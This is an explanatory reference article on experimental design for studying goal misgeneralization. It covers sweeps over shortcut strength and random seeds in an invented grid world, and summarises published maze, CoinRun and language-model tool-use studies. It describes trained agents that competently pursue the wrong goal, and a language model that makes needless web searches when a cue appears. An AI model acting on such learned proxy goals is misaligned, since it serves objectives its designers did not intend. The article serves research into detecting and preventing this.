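# Varying shortcut strength and random seeds to test reinforcement learning results

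## What the experiment is and what it is for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Researchers have long used this method to train game-playing programs and robots, and companies now use it to train language models that search the web or run code.

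An agent can earn high reward in training by following a simpler rule, or shortcut, instead of learning the behaviour its designer intended. Both earn the same reward in training, so the difference appears only in situations where they lead to different actions. Researchers study this problem by deliberately creating it in small simulated worlds. They train many agents, varying how often the shortcut earns reward (its strength) to see whether a finding depends on the strength they chose, and repeating each training run with different random seeds to see whether it depends on chance.

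### Policies, episodes and returns

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training changes the network's numerical weights. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and most algorithms count later rewards for less, which favours short routes. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 adds 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, to the return if it arrives on the tenth step, and about 0.68 if it arrives on the fortieth.

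After training, researchers test the agent in situations it has not met before. New situations of the same kind as the training ones can show whether the agent has merely memorised its training, but they cannot show whether it has learned the simpler rule, because that rule still works in them. To detect the rule, researchers need to change the situations so that following it no longer produces the behaviour the designer wanted.

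### An invented grid world

The agent moves through a grid of 11 by 11 squares with walls scattered across it. It starts on a random open square and can move up, down, left or right. The goal is on another square, which the agent can see. The only reward is 1, for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. If the agent hasn't reached the goal after 100 steps, the episode ends without a reward. Each arrangement of walls, start and goal is a level, and every training episode uses a new one. In most training levels the goal is in the top-right corner, and in the rest it is on some other open square. The level generator discards any level in which the agent could not reach both the goal and the corner.

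The example is invented, but it stays close to mazes that researchers use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a 13-by-13 maze in which a simulated mouse has up to 128 steps to find a piece of cheese, usually in the top-left corner. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses 8-by-8 mazes and subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward for every step that does not reach the goal. Brown and Young defend such toy settings by arguing that a theory of how training shapes goals needs conditions the researcher can vary systematically. Simple mazes also take less computing time. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) replaced a maze of varying size with a plain 5-by-5 one, which cut the graphics-processor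 time for training one agent from about 40 hours to about 40 minutes and let them train over a thousand agents.

### Shortcuts and goal misgeneralization

In the grid world, the intended behaviour is "go to the goal", wherever the goal is. "Go to the corner" is a shortcut, meaning a rule that earns reward in training because it matches the intended behaviour there, but fails where the two differ. A disambiguating episode is one in which the two lead to different outcomes. Here, that is any episode with the goal away from the corner.

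When the goal has moved, a trained agent might walk to it. It might instead bump into walls or wander until time runs out, in which case it has lost its skill at navigating. Or it might navigate an unfamiliar maze competently to the empty corner and stay there. This last outcome is an instance of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from loss of skill, partly because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. In the paper's best-known example, the video game CoinRun, agents trained with a coin always at the far end of the level generally ignored the coin when it was placed elsewhere. The term comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues,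 2022), which also requires that an observer can attribute some goal to the agent's bad behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions, and the grid world meets both. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new mazes, so the walls and the starting square change from level to level. If the maze were fixed, the agent could earn its reward by memorising one series of moves, and it would get stuck in a new maze. Second, some other objective must coincide with the intended one in training and separate from it later. These conditions do not guarantee that the agent will adopt the shortcut.

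The reward is not at fault, because in every level the agent earns it for reaching the goal and never for reaching the corner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, treats goal misgeneralization and "goal misspecification" as separate routes to misaligned systems. In goal misspecification, developers or users give the system an imperfect version of what they want. The concern now extends beyond mazes to language-model agents. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents on questions where an irrelevant text tag accompanies the factual questions, which usually require a web search. They then attach the same tag to mathematics problems to see whether the agents search anyway.

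### The strength of the shortcut

k measures how strong the shortcut is. In the grid world, it is the share of training levels with the goal in the top-right corner. Since each episode uses one new level, k is also roughly the share of training episodes in which going to the corner earns the reward. The actual share is slightly higher because an agent heading for the corner occasionally steps on a goal elsewhere by accident.

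The value of k should matter because it determines how much reward an agent loses by always going to the corner instead of the goal. If we ignore discounting and accidents, an agent that always goes to the goal earns an average of 1 per training episode, and one that always goes to the corner earns k, so the gap is 1 − k. At k = 0.50, the corner rule loses half the available reward, and training strongly discourages it. At k = 0.99, it loses one hundredth, so about 1,000 of every 100,000 training episodes reward the goal rule and not the corner rule. At k = 1, the gap is zero, and the reward cannot distinguish the two rules.

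Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a formal version of this point. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that training may end at any policy whose average return is within a small margin ε of the best possible, and that disambiguating levels make up at most a fraction ε of the training levels. Then at least one of the policies at which training may end pursues the wrong goal throughout. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. It doesn't account for the biases of the network and the algorithm, which may favour one rule over another, so experiments are needed to find out whether training ends at such a policy for a given k.

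The letter k is this reference's own notation, and published studies use other names. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write α for the share of disambiguating levels, so their α is roughly 1 − k. Langosco and colleagues use no letter and give the percentage of training levels with a randomly placed coin, which also falls as k rises. Yang and colleagues use "Corr." for the share of tagged training examples in which the tag goes with the tool. It excludes examples without the tag, so a Corr. of 0.9 and a k of 0.9 describe different training sets.

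### Seeds, runs and the table

During training, the program randomly sets the network's initial weights, builds the levels, and picks many of the agent's actions so that the agent tries things out. It makes these choices using random number generators, and the seed is the number that starts them. A seed fixes only the choices that the program ties to it. In the maze experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, it determines the initial weights and the training levels, and agents that differ only in their seed can end up pursuing different objects.

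A run is one complete training of one agent, with one value of k and one seed. A cell is all the runs that share one value of k and one training method. The table below shows invented outcomes for 20 runs in the grid world with one training method, so each column is a cell and each entry is a run. After each run, the researcher tests the agent on levels where the goal is away from the corner and records where the agent went in most of them.

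| | k = 0.50 | k = 0.90 | k = 0.99 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | goal | goal | corner | corner |
| Seed 2 | goal | goal | goal | corner |
| Seed 3 | goal | corner | goal | corner |
| Seed 4 | goal | goal | corner | corner |
| Seed 5 | goal | goal | corner | corner |
| Shortcut rate | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The shortcut rate is the share of runs in a cell whose trained agent follows the shortcut, by a criterion the researcher sets beforehand. Comparing the columns tests whether a finding depends on the chosen shortcut strength, and comparing the rows tests whether it depends on chance in training.

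Each row holds four different agents, not one agent observed at four strengths. The four runs with seed 1 may well start from identical weights, but a different k puts the goal in different places, so the agents have different experiences and their training soon diverges.

### Four designs and the claims they support

The simplest design uses one strength and one seed. A researcher trains a single agent with seed 1 at k = 0.99, moves the goal, and sees the agent walk to the corner. One well-documented case like this is enough to show that such training *can* produce such an agent, but not how often it does. With seed 2, the agent would have gone to the goal, and the researcher might have reported that placing the goal elsewhere in 1% of levels is enough to prevent the shortcut. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of an agent's behaviour may be true of one trained network but no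 longer hold after retraining with another seed. Langosco and colleagues aimed to demonstrate that goal misgeneralization occurs at all, but they still report that the behaviour recurred across several seeds.

With many strengths and one seed, the researcher has a single row. With seed 1, the agents go to the goal up to k = 0.90 and to the corner from 0.99. With seed 2, the change happens somewhere above 0.99. Seed 3 produces a corner agent at 0.90 and a goal agent at 0.99, and a researcher who had only that row might try to explain why agents are less likely to take a stronger shortcut. A row supports claims about the particular agents in it, and it can serve as a pilot that shows roughly which strengths deserve more runs. A row with dozens of closely spaced strengths can support somewhat more if the researcher is willing to assume that the shortcut rate changes smoothly with k, because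 neighbouring runs then serve as rough repeats of one another. That assumption is least safe where the rate changes abruptly, and such a change is often what the researcher is investigating.

Training with many seeds at one shortcut strength gives a column. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this in their basic experiment, where they trained 100 agents by the same procedure, changed only the seed, and tested every agent on the same 1,000 levels. A column supports claims about how often a training set-up leads to the shortcut and how much the resulting agents differ, but only at that strength. A researcher who ran only the column at k = 1 would find five corner agents out of five and could fairly report that the shortcut is the usual result when the goal is always in the corner. It would be a mistake to conclude that the training method is prone to shortcuts in general, because at k = 0.90 four agents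 in five go to the goal. The mistake matters in practice because a shortcut in real training data may well be imperfect.

Only the design with many strengths and many seeds supports claims about how reliance on the shortcut changes with k. The researcher can plot the shortcut rate against k to get a strength-response curve, then check whether it climbs gradually or has a threshold, a narrow range of k within which reliance changes sharply. The spread within each column roughly indicates how much of the difference between columns could be due to chance. With five runs per column, as in the invented table, that could be a good deal of it.

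The full design is also the one to use for comparing training methods, with a separate table for each method. Suppose that at k = 0.99 the first method produced three corner agents in five runs and the second produced one, while at k = 1 both produced five in five. Testing only at k = 1 would show no difference between the methods, while testing only at k = 0.99 would show an improvement. With both results, the researcher can say that the second method may help when some training levels have the goal away from the corner, though this rests on a difference of two runs, and that there is no sign of it helping when none do.

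## Defining shortcut strength and measuring reliance on the shortcut

The parameter k measures only a shortcut's reliability, or how often it earns the reward. A shortcut can also be strong because it yields more reward than the intended behaviour, or because the network learns it more easily. An experimenter can vary each of these separately, and the resulting curves measure different things.

### Reliability, payoff and ease of learning

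Payoff is how much more reward the agent gets from the shortcut than from the intended behaviour in episodes where both succeed. In the grid world it is zero, because both rules lead the agent along the same route when the goal is in the corner. The experimenter could create a payoff by hiding the goal until the agent has spent two steps looking at a map. An agent that always heads for the corner would skip the map and collect its reward two steps sooner. A bonus given only for taking the shortcut would have a similar effect.

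A shortcut's ease of learning depends on how simple or conspicuous it is to the network. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this in a maze that holds a piece of cheese and a dish, usually on the same square. Only the cheese earns a reward, so "go to the dish" is a shortcut that usually works. The network receives the maze as a stack of grids of zeros and ones. One grid marks the cheese, and the researchers changed how many grids mark the dish. With one dish grid, agents were fairly robust even when levels that separate the two objects were very rare. With more dish grids, standard training on a fixed mix of levels was significantly more likely to produce agents that go for the dish. The extra grids did not change how often going to the dish earned the reward or how much it earned.

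Frequent feedback can also make a shortcut easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where each chest needs a key and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need. One reason, the researchers suggest, is that an agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, so "collect keys" is a less sparse objective.

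Studies of classifiers, which are networks that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, separate a feature's reliability from its ease of learning more fully. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these "predictivity" and "availability", and note that an earlier formal notion of a feature's strength mixed them. They generated data with a core feature that indicated the right category 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that did so at most as often, then amplified the shortcut feature's signal in the input. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less predictive. In a version with images, a classifier relied more on the colour of a large circle than on that of a small square, although the square's colour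 was more predictive.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, instead held reliability fixed by using training images in which colour, shape, size and orientation each identified the category perfectly. They then tested the networks on new combinations, such as a small blue triangle whose size, colour and shape pointed to three different categories. All three kinds of network relied most on colour, two of them almost exclusively, and the ranking of cues varied little over ten random initialisations. When the researchers removed colour from the set of cues, the networks relied most on size.

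A threshold in k therefore applies only to the cue used to measure it. If placing the goal elsewhere in 2% of levels prevents a shortcut based on location, the same 2% may be too little to prevent one based on a bright colour. Comparing cues requires a measure of how easy each one is to learn. For classifiers, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) calculates how well the labels that a feature would assign by itself align with the network's neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example changes the network's output on another. The network learns a feature faster when the alignment is closer. This measure assumes a fixed set of labelled data, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's data change with its behaviour. A rougher method for agents is to train some on each cue alone and compare how quickly they learn.

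### The training incentive

The gap of 1 − k between the two rules leaves out accidental successes. To include them, let q be the chance that an agent heading for the corner hits the goal by accident when the goal is elsewhere. If we ignore discounting, this agent earns 1 in a share k of the training episodes and q on average in the rest:

return of the shortcut agent = k + (1 − k)q

A perfect intended agent earns 1 in every episode. The gap between them is

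1 − k − (1 − k)q = (1 − k)(1 − q).

With k = 0.98 and q = 0.2, the shortcut agent earns 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.984 per episode on average, which is 0.016 less than the intended agent. Over 1,000 training episodes, the intended agent collects about 16 more rewards. At k = 1 the gap is still zero for any q.

| k | Return of the shortcut agent (q = 0.2) | Gap | Disambiguating episodes per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
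| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 50,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.920 | 0.080 | 10,000 |
| 0.98 | 0.984 | 0.016 | 2,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.9992 | 0.0008 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case in the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues uses the same arithmetic, because a policy that is optimal everywhere except in the disambiguating levels loses at most the share of those levels.

If looking at the map reduces the intended agent's return by c in every episode, the gap shrinks to (1 − k)(1 − q) − c and can become negative. Spending two steps on the map at a discount of 0.99 reduces the return by about 0.02, which is more than the 0.016 available at k = 0.98. The shortcut then gets more reward in training than the behaviour the designer wanted, so the experiment becomes one about goal misspecification. Two set-ups can also have the same gap but different training data. With k = 0.90 and c = 0.064, the gap is again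 0.016, but training contains five times as many disambiguating episodes as at k = 0.98, so there is little reason to expect both set-ups to produce the same agents.

How easy each rule is to learn doesn't change the reward gap between fully trained agents, but it can change which rule earns more during training. Suppose that partway through training at k = 0.98, an agent using the corner rule would succeed in 95% of the levels where the goal is in the corner, while an agent using the goal rule would succeed in only 90% of all levels because it doesn't yet recognise the goal reliably. With q = 0.2, the expected reward is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.935 for the corner rule and 0.90 for the goal rule. The corner rule's lead of 0.035 is more than twice the lead the goal rule will have once the agent has mastered both. Further training may reverse the agent's preference, or the agent may already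 have settled into the corner rule.

### Choosing the values of k

A sweep needs a control value at which the shortcut's cue carries no information. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, which varies the share of text-tagged questions that are factual, that value is 50%. Their training set has 500 factual and 500 mathematics questions, so a tag that appears equally often on both kinds does not help predict which tool the agent will need. At 0%, the tag would appear only on mathematics questions and would identify them perfectly. If 70% of the questions in the training set were factual, the control value would be 70%.

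The grid world needs a different control because at k = 0.50 the corner holds the goal in half of all levels, far more often than any other square. In a level with 80 open squares, the corner is as likely as any other square to hold the goal when k = 1/80, or 0.0125. At k = 0 the agent could learn that the goal is never in the corner. The baseline of Abdel Sadek and colleagues with 100% "distinguishing" levels works like this control, because the generator for those levels can place the cheese anywhere in the maze.

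At the other end, k = 1 shows which rule the network and the algorithm learn when the reward does not favor one rule over another. If agents go to the goal even then, lower values of k will probably reveal little about that shortcut.

Even spacing between the two ends is often a poor choice because the gap is proportional to 1 − k. With values at 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, all the weak incentives fall between the last two points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues spaced their shares of disambiguating levels by ratio, from 0.1 down to 0.00001, which corresponds to k from 0.9 to 0.99999. Yang and colleagues used even steps of ten percentage points from 50% to 100%, and most of the change in behaviour occurred between two neighbouring values. A researcher can run a coarse pilot and then add values where behaviour changes, with the number of added values depending on how many runs are feasible.

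### What else changes with k

Putting the goal in the corner more often can also make the levels harder. On an empty 11-by-11 grid, a random starting square is on average about 10 steps from the corner but only about 7 from another random square, so raising k lengthens the average route. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, about 18% of levels with the cheese in the corner had no route to it, compared with about 7% of levels with the cheese elsewhere, because walls cut off a corner more easily. The experimenter can discard unsolvable levels and choose starting squares so that route lengths have the same distribution wherever the goal is. If agents trained at the control value succeed equally often whether or not the goal is in the corner, difficulty is probably well matched.

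The variety of the levels also falls as k rises. At k = 1 the agent never sees the goal outside the corner, so if it ignores a goal elsewhere, the reason may be that it lacks practice at reaching other places. One remedy is to use a shortcut that isn't tied to a place. For example, if the cheese and dish can appear together on any square, the mouse practises routes to every part of the maze at every k. The experimenter can also hold k fixed and change the variety separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this by confining the cheese in their disambiguating levels to a region around the corner, then testing with the cheese anywhere. Agents from standard training scored low whatever the size of the region, so greater variety alone did not solve the problem in that experiment.

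Total reward is another confound. A half-trained agent that tends towards the corner collects more rewards at k = 0.98 than at k = 0.50, and the extra feedback may help it learn basic navigation faster. A sweep over payoff has the same problem if each setting adds a larger bonus, but the experimenter can offset the bonus by keeping the maximum reward per episode constant. To account for the remaining differences in learning speed, the experimenter can save copies of each agent during training and compare those that have reached the same success rate on ordinary levels. These copies will have had different amounts of training, so a comparison at equal training length is also useful.

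The number of disambiguating episodes is harder to separate from k, because it is (1 − k) times the length of training. In 100,000 episodes there are 2,000 disambiguating ones at k = 0.98 and 100 at k = 0.999. To test whether the share or the number matters, an experimenter can run one series with the length of training fixed and another with the number of disambiguating episodes fixed. Keeping that number at 2,000 takes 2 million episodes at k = 0.999. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried longer training in the maze with the dish, using three seeds. With one disambiguating level in 1,000, standard training gradually stopped producing agents with the wrong goal after 200 million steps. With rarer disambiguating levels, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training fell short of what most of the alternative training methods achieved within 200 million. If the experimenter fixes training length in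 steps rather than episodes, an agent that finishes its episodes quickly gets more of them.

*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) provides small artificial environments in which researchers can separately set the delay and density of rewards, random noise, irrelevant features and the form of the observations. A complete training run took about 35 seconds on one laptop core, and a sweep of five reward delays with ten seeds each took about half an hour. The irrelevant features change independently of everything that affects the reward, so they are distractions rather than shortcuts. To study shortcuts, a researcher would have to correlate such a feature with the rewarded states and make the strength of that correlation adjustable.

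### Testing for reliance on the shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows why test conditions should differ from training conditions, using a small network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. The network did very well on new pictures that resembled the training ones, but a test set with the shapes in other places showed that it had learned their locations. The equivalent test in the grid world uses disambiguating episodes. Every agent should face the same set of these episodes, whatever k it trained with, and the researcher should record whether the agent reached the goal, the corner or neither.

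Keeping "neither" as a separate outcome distinguishes an agent's goal from its ability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues get the same information by scoring each agent twice on the levels where the rules differ, once for reaching the cheese and once for reaching the corner. A low cheese score with a high corner score indicates the wrong goal, while two low scores indicate a loss of skill. Some of their test mazes have no route to the cheese, so they use the score of agents trained only on levels where the rules differ as the realistic maximum. Langosco and colleagues measure the CoinRun agent's skill by counting how often it dies or gets stuck on levels like those in training, and measure its goal on levels with the coin moved.

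An agent running to the end of a CoinRun level will sometimes hit a coin that is in its way, so reaching the coin has to be compared with a baseline rate of accidental success. Langosco and colleagues estimated this rate by calculating how often an agent that cannot see the coin would hit it. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than such an agent would. The baseline can also be used to correct the measured success rate. Suppose an agent heads for the goal in a share p of the test episodes and always gets there, and in the rest hits it by accident with chance q. It then reaches the goal in a share m = p + (1 − p)q, which gives p = (m − q)/(1 − q). With q = 0.2, an agent that reaches the goal in 36% of tests is heading for it in only 20%. An agent heading for one object can also hit another by accident, so when Langosco and colleagues made agents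 choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they left out the cases where the only way to the gem led through the line.

When researchers can add or remove the cue behind a shortcut, each test question can serve as its own control. Yang and colleagues give the agent the same mathematics problem with and without a tag that acts as the cue, then subtract the web search rate without the tag from the rate with it. After training with a tag that resembles a web-index label, their agent searched on 40.1% of tagged school-level problems and 0.9% of untagged ones, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. Its answers were correct 83.0% of the time with the tag and 84.4% without. Checking only the answers would have revealed almost none of this difference in searching, because the agent could ignore the search results and still solve the problem.

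The tag's effect should also be measured in models trained without the correlation, as a baseline. On one set of factual questions, a tag typical of Python scripts raised needless Python calls by 5.2 points in an agent trained with that tag. The same tag raised them by 4.1 points in an agent trained without any tags and by 3.4 points in the model before training, so most of the 5.2-point increase is not evidence of a learned shortcut.

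*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) uses a fuller set of tests. Its models learn to rate image quality by reinforcement learning, with a cue that either matches the human ratings or is independent of them. The tests present the cue aligned with the ratings, independent of them, reversed or removed. When the cue was aligned, models trained with the matching cue had a rank correlation with the human ratings 0.026 to 0.069 higher than models trained with the independent cue. For two meaningless cues, an arbitrary letter and a repeated sentence, removing the cue eliminated this advantage but did not push the models below those trained with the independent cue. They had learned to use the cue without losing their ability to judge images. The initial model was already sensitive to some cues. Training with independent cues nearly removed this sensitivity and training with matching cues greatly increased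 it, so a measurement taken only after training could not show what the training had added.

When the shortcut is a location, a researcher can't remove it but can move the goal within the same maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 levels that had the same walls and starting square but put the cheese in a different place each time. The results map where the agent still finds the cheese, which a single average would not show. For example, an agent may go to cheese near the corner but ignore cheese further away.

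Some reliance on a cue can be sensible. If the goal is invisible in some levels, an optimal agent trained at k = 0.98 heads for the corner in those levels, because the goal is probably there. To allow for this in classifiers, Hermann and colleagues measure how closely a network's decisions follow the shortcut feature compared with the core feature, then subtract the same quantity for the statistically optimal classifier and count only the excess as shortcut bias. In the grid world with a visible goal, the optimal agent gives no weight to the corner, so no subtraction is needed.

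A changed test can also be harder than the training task, in which case a lower score doesn't prove that the agent used a shortcut. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by making Atari games simpler. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle to judge where the ball is. In the modified version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. To check that such changes don't make the games harder, the researchers had 128 people each play one of 15 games and a variation of it. Every kind of agent they tested scored markedly lower on the variations overall. This is good evidence that the agents depended on something people don't need, but weaker evidence of what it was. In Pong, for example, the score could also have fallen because the agent had never seen a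 still paddle in training.

### When lack of skill looks like the absence of a shortcut

An agent that hasn't learned the task may also show no sign of relying on the shortcut. Suppose that after training at k = 0.98, an agent reaches the corner in 10% of the disambiguating tests, reaches the goal in 5%, and wanders until time runs out in the other 85%. A researcher who recorded only the corner rate would report very little reliance on the shortcut. But the agent cannot navigate, so the test provides almost no evidence about where it would go if it could.

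Something similar may explain an asymmetry in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. Tags suggesting web searches, attached to factual questions in training, led to many needless searches on mathematics problems. Tags suggesting programming, attached to mathematics problems in training, led to hardly any needless Python calls on factual questions, although the correlation was just as strong. During training, the agents' accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. The researchers conclude that the shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use.

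The programming tags might also have been weaker cues, so the researchers swapped the tags between tasks. When they attached programming tags to the factual questions, which the agents did learn to answer, needless searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points, compared with 39.2 points for the web-index tag. When they attached search tags to the mathematics problems, needless Python calls did not rise meaningfully. So the match between tag and tool seems to matter a good deal. The evidence that skill matters is weaker, because the task the agents failed to learn was also the only one that called for Python, and each condition had a single seed. A cleaner test would compare agents at different stages of learning one task with one tool.

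In the grid world, the remedy is to test skill first, on levels like those used in training, with a minimum set beforehand, such as reaching the goal in 90% of them. Runs below the minimum should count as unskilled, not as free of the shortcut. Excluding them creates another problem if agents fail the skill test more often at some values of k than at others, because the remaining runs are then a selected group. It is safer to report the number of goal, corner and unskilled runs for each experimental cell, so that readers can see whether a low shortcut rate comes from agents that go to the goal or from agents that fail the skill test.

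## What published sweeps over shortcut strength have found

Agents generally rely less on a shortcut when more of their training episodes contradict it, but the share needed varies across published sweeps. In the video game CoinRun, contradicting the shortcut in 2% of levels made a large difference. In a simple maze, agents kept going to the wrong place until the share reached about 10%. A language model kept following a misleading cue even when a fifth of the examples with that cue contradicted it. The tasks may account for part of this variation, but the studies also differ in their definition of strength, length of training and number of seeds.

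### How many disambiguating levels are enough

Langosco and colleagues ran the earliest of these sweeps, in 2022. They trained CoinRun agents on sets of levels that differed in how often the coin was in a random place instead of at the end of the level. Agents trained with random coins in just 2% of levels (about 2,000 of 100,000, or a k of about 0.98) missed the coin much less often than agents trained with it always at the end. Larger shares of random coins reduced misses further.

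If the researchers had trained agents only at k = 1, they would have missed how little it takes to weaken this shortcut, and if they had trained only at k = 0.98, they might have concluded that CoinRun agents learn to seek the coin without much trouble. They tested no values between 0% and 2% random-coin levels, so the sweep doesn't show whether 200 such levels would have worked as well as 2,000. They also mention multiple seeds without saying how many, so it is unclear how much the agents varied. Computing time may have limited the number of seeds. Each run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so ten seeds at each of five strengths would have taken 1,500 hours.

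Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much rarer disambiguating levels, which made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels. They used the maze with the cheese in the corner (the corner maze), the maze with the dish (the dish maze), and their own version of the task with keys and chests (the key maze). In the key maze, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while disambiguating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

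With standard training, agents in the corner maze and the key maze pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were disambiguating (k = 0.90). In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this (k = 0.99). The conversion to k is most approximate in the key maze, where collecting too many keys delays the reward but doesn't forfeit it. The agents did well on ordinary levels, and as they reached the cheese less often in the disambiguating ones, they reached the corner or the dish more often, so their low scores reflect a wrong goal more than poor navigation. The corner maze result is based on eight seeds.

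A small percentage can still be a large number of levels. The training program draws 256 new levels for every 32,768 steps, so 200 million steps cover about 1.56 million levels. When 1% of the levels in the corner maze were disambiguating, an agent saw roughly 15,600 of them and still learned to go to the corner. The CoinRun agents also trained for 200 million steps, but about 2,000 random-coin levels made a large difference for them, though they could see each level more than once.

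The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason. CoinRun agents see pixels, while the mouse receives grids of zeros and ones, and the learning rate was ten times higher in CoinRun. The criterion for CoinRun, a large improvement, is also weaker than the mouse reliably reaching the cheese. Still, the share of disambiguating levels that works in one task is a poor guide to the share another task needs.

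Langosco and colleagues ran another sweep in a maze, where they placed the cheese within a region at the upper right in every training level and increased the size of that region from 1 to 16. They then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions found it more often, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer worked reliably in training.

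How this parameter translates into k depends on the shortcut. Suppose the region is a square, its size is its side length, and the cheese is equally likely to be in any cell inside it. At size 4, the cheese is in the exact corner in only one level in 16, so the rule "go to the corner" has a k of about 0.06. The rule "go to the upper-right area and look for the cheese there" has a k of 1 at every size, because the cheese is always in that area during training. An agent that learned the second rule would behave as the researchers observed.

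In CoinRun, by contrast, randomly placed coins were rare but could appear anywhere a test coin could. The range of positions in the disambiguating levels can therefore matter as well as the share of such levels. A researcher who tested only one region size might have concluded that varying the cheese's position is useless, if the region was small, or missed the location shortcut, if it was large.

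### Training methods that search for disambiguating levels

Standard training optimises for average return over its mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared it with methods designed to minimise the agent's worst-case regret, where regret is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. In the grid world at k = 0.999, the corner rule loses only about 0.001 per episode on average, but its regret in each disambiguating level is close to 1, however rare those levels are.

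The researchers prove that minimising worst-case regret prevents an agent from learning the wrong goal. A perfect agent has zero regret in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including one made up entirely of disambiguating levels. This holds whatever the share of disambiguating levels in the original training mix. In theory, then, the strength-response curve is flat, with almost no reliance on the shortcut at any k. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level and that training can search every possible level for those with the highest regret.

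Actual training methods only approximate this. Prioritised level replay samples levels from the ordinary mix, stores up to 4,096 of those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on the stored levels. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could add a wall or move the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a disambiguating one, so both methods had to sample a disambiguating level from the ordinary mix before they could train on any.

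Calculating regret also requires the best possible return in each level. The researchers tried both using the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level and computing the exact value with a path-finding algorithm.

In the corner maze, standard training failed when 1% of the levels were disambiguating, but all of these methods avoided the wrong goal at that share, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret avoided the wrong goal in all three mazes at every share above zero, even when only one level in 100,000 was disambiguating. It made near-copies of the rare levels, so levels like these became a much larger part of the agent's training.

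Estimated regret was less reliable. In the key maze, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than standard training. Chests are scarce in the disambiguating levels, so an agent rarely gets a high return by luck, and the estimate of how much better the agent could have done is then too low.

Comparing the methods at only one strength would have given a misleading ranking. In the corner maze at k = 0.90, standard training looks about as good as the other methods. At k = 0.99, every regret-based method beats it, and the regret-based methods begin to differ from one another at still higher values. At k = 1, neither prioritised replay nor the main version of ACCEL has any disambiguating levels to work with. When the researchers let ACCEL's changes move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL avoided the wrong goal even at k = 1.

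For these methods, k describes the mix of levels the program samples from, which can differ greatly from the levels the agent trains on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also plotted the share of disambiguating levels that each program actually used. In most cases it was well above the share in the original mix. The exception was estimated regret in the key maze, which is also where ACCEL failed. This pattern supports their explanation that the regret-based methods help by giving the agent more practice on disambiguating levels.

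### Tool use by a language model

Yang and colleagues varied the strength of a shortcut in the training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The cue was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that look up information before answering. Shortcut strength was measured by Corr., here the share of training examples with the cue that were factual questions. The researchers then counted the model's needless web searches on mathematics problems.

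The table shows the results on DeepMath, a set of difficult problems, and GSM8K, a set of school-level ones. Each figure is the rate with the cue minus the rate without it, in percentage points.

| Corr. | Searches, DeepMath | Searches, GSM8K | Correct answers, DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 | −8.6 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 | −1.6 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 | −3.6 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
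| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 | −5.4 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 | −5.2 |

The extra searching disappears on both sets of problems between 80% and 70%. The share of correct answers on DeepMath does not change abruptly over that range. The researchers suggest a threshold effect but call it an open question whether the same threshold holds for other cues and scales of training.

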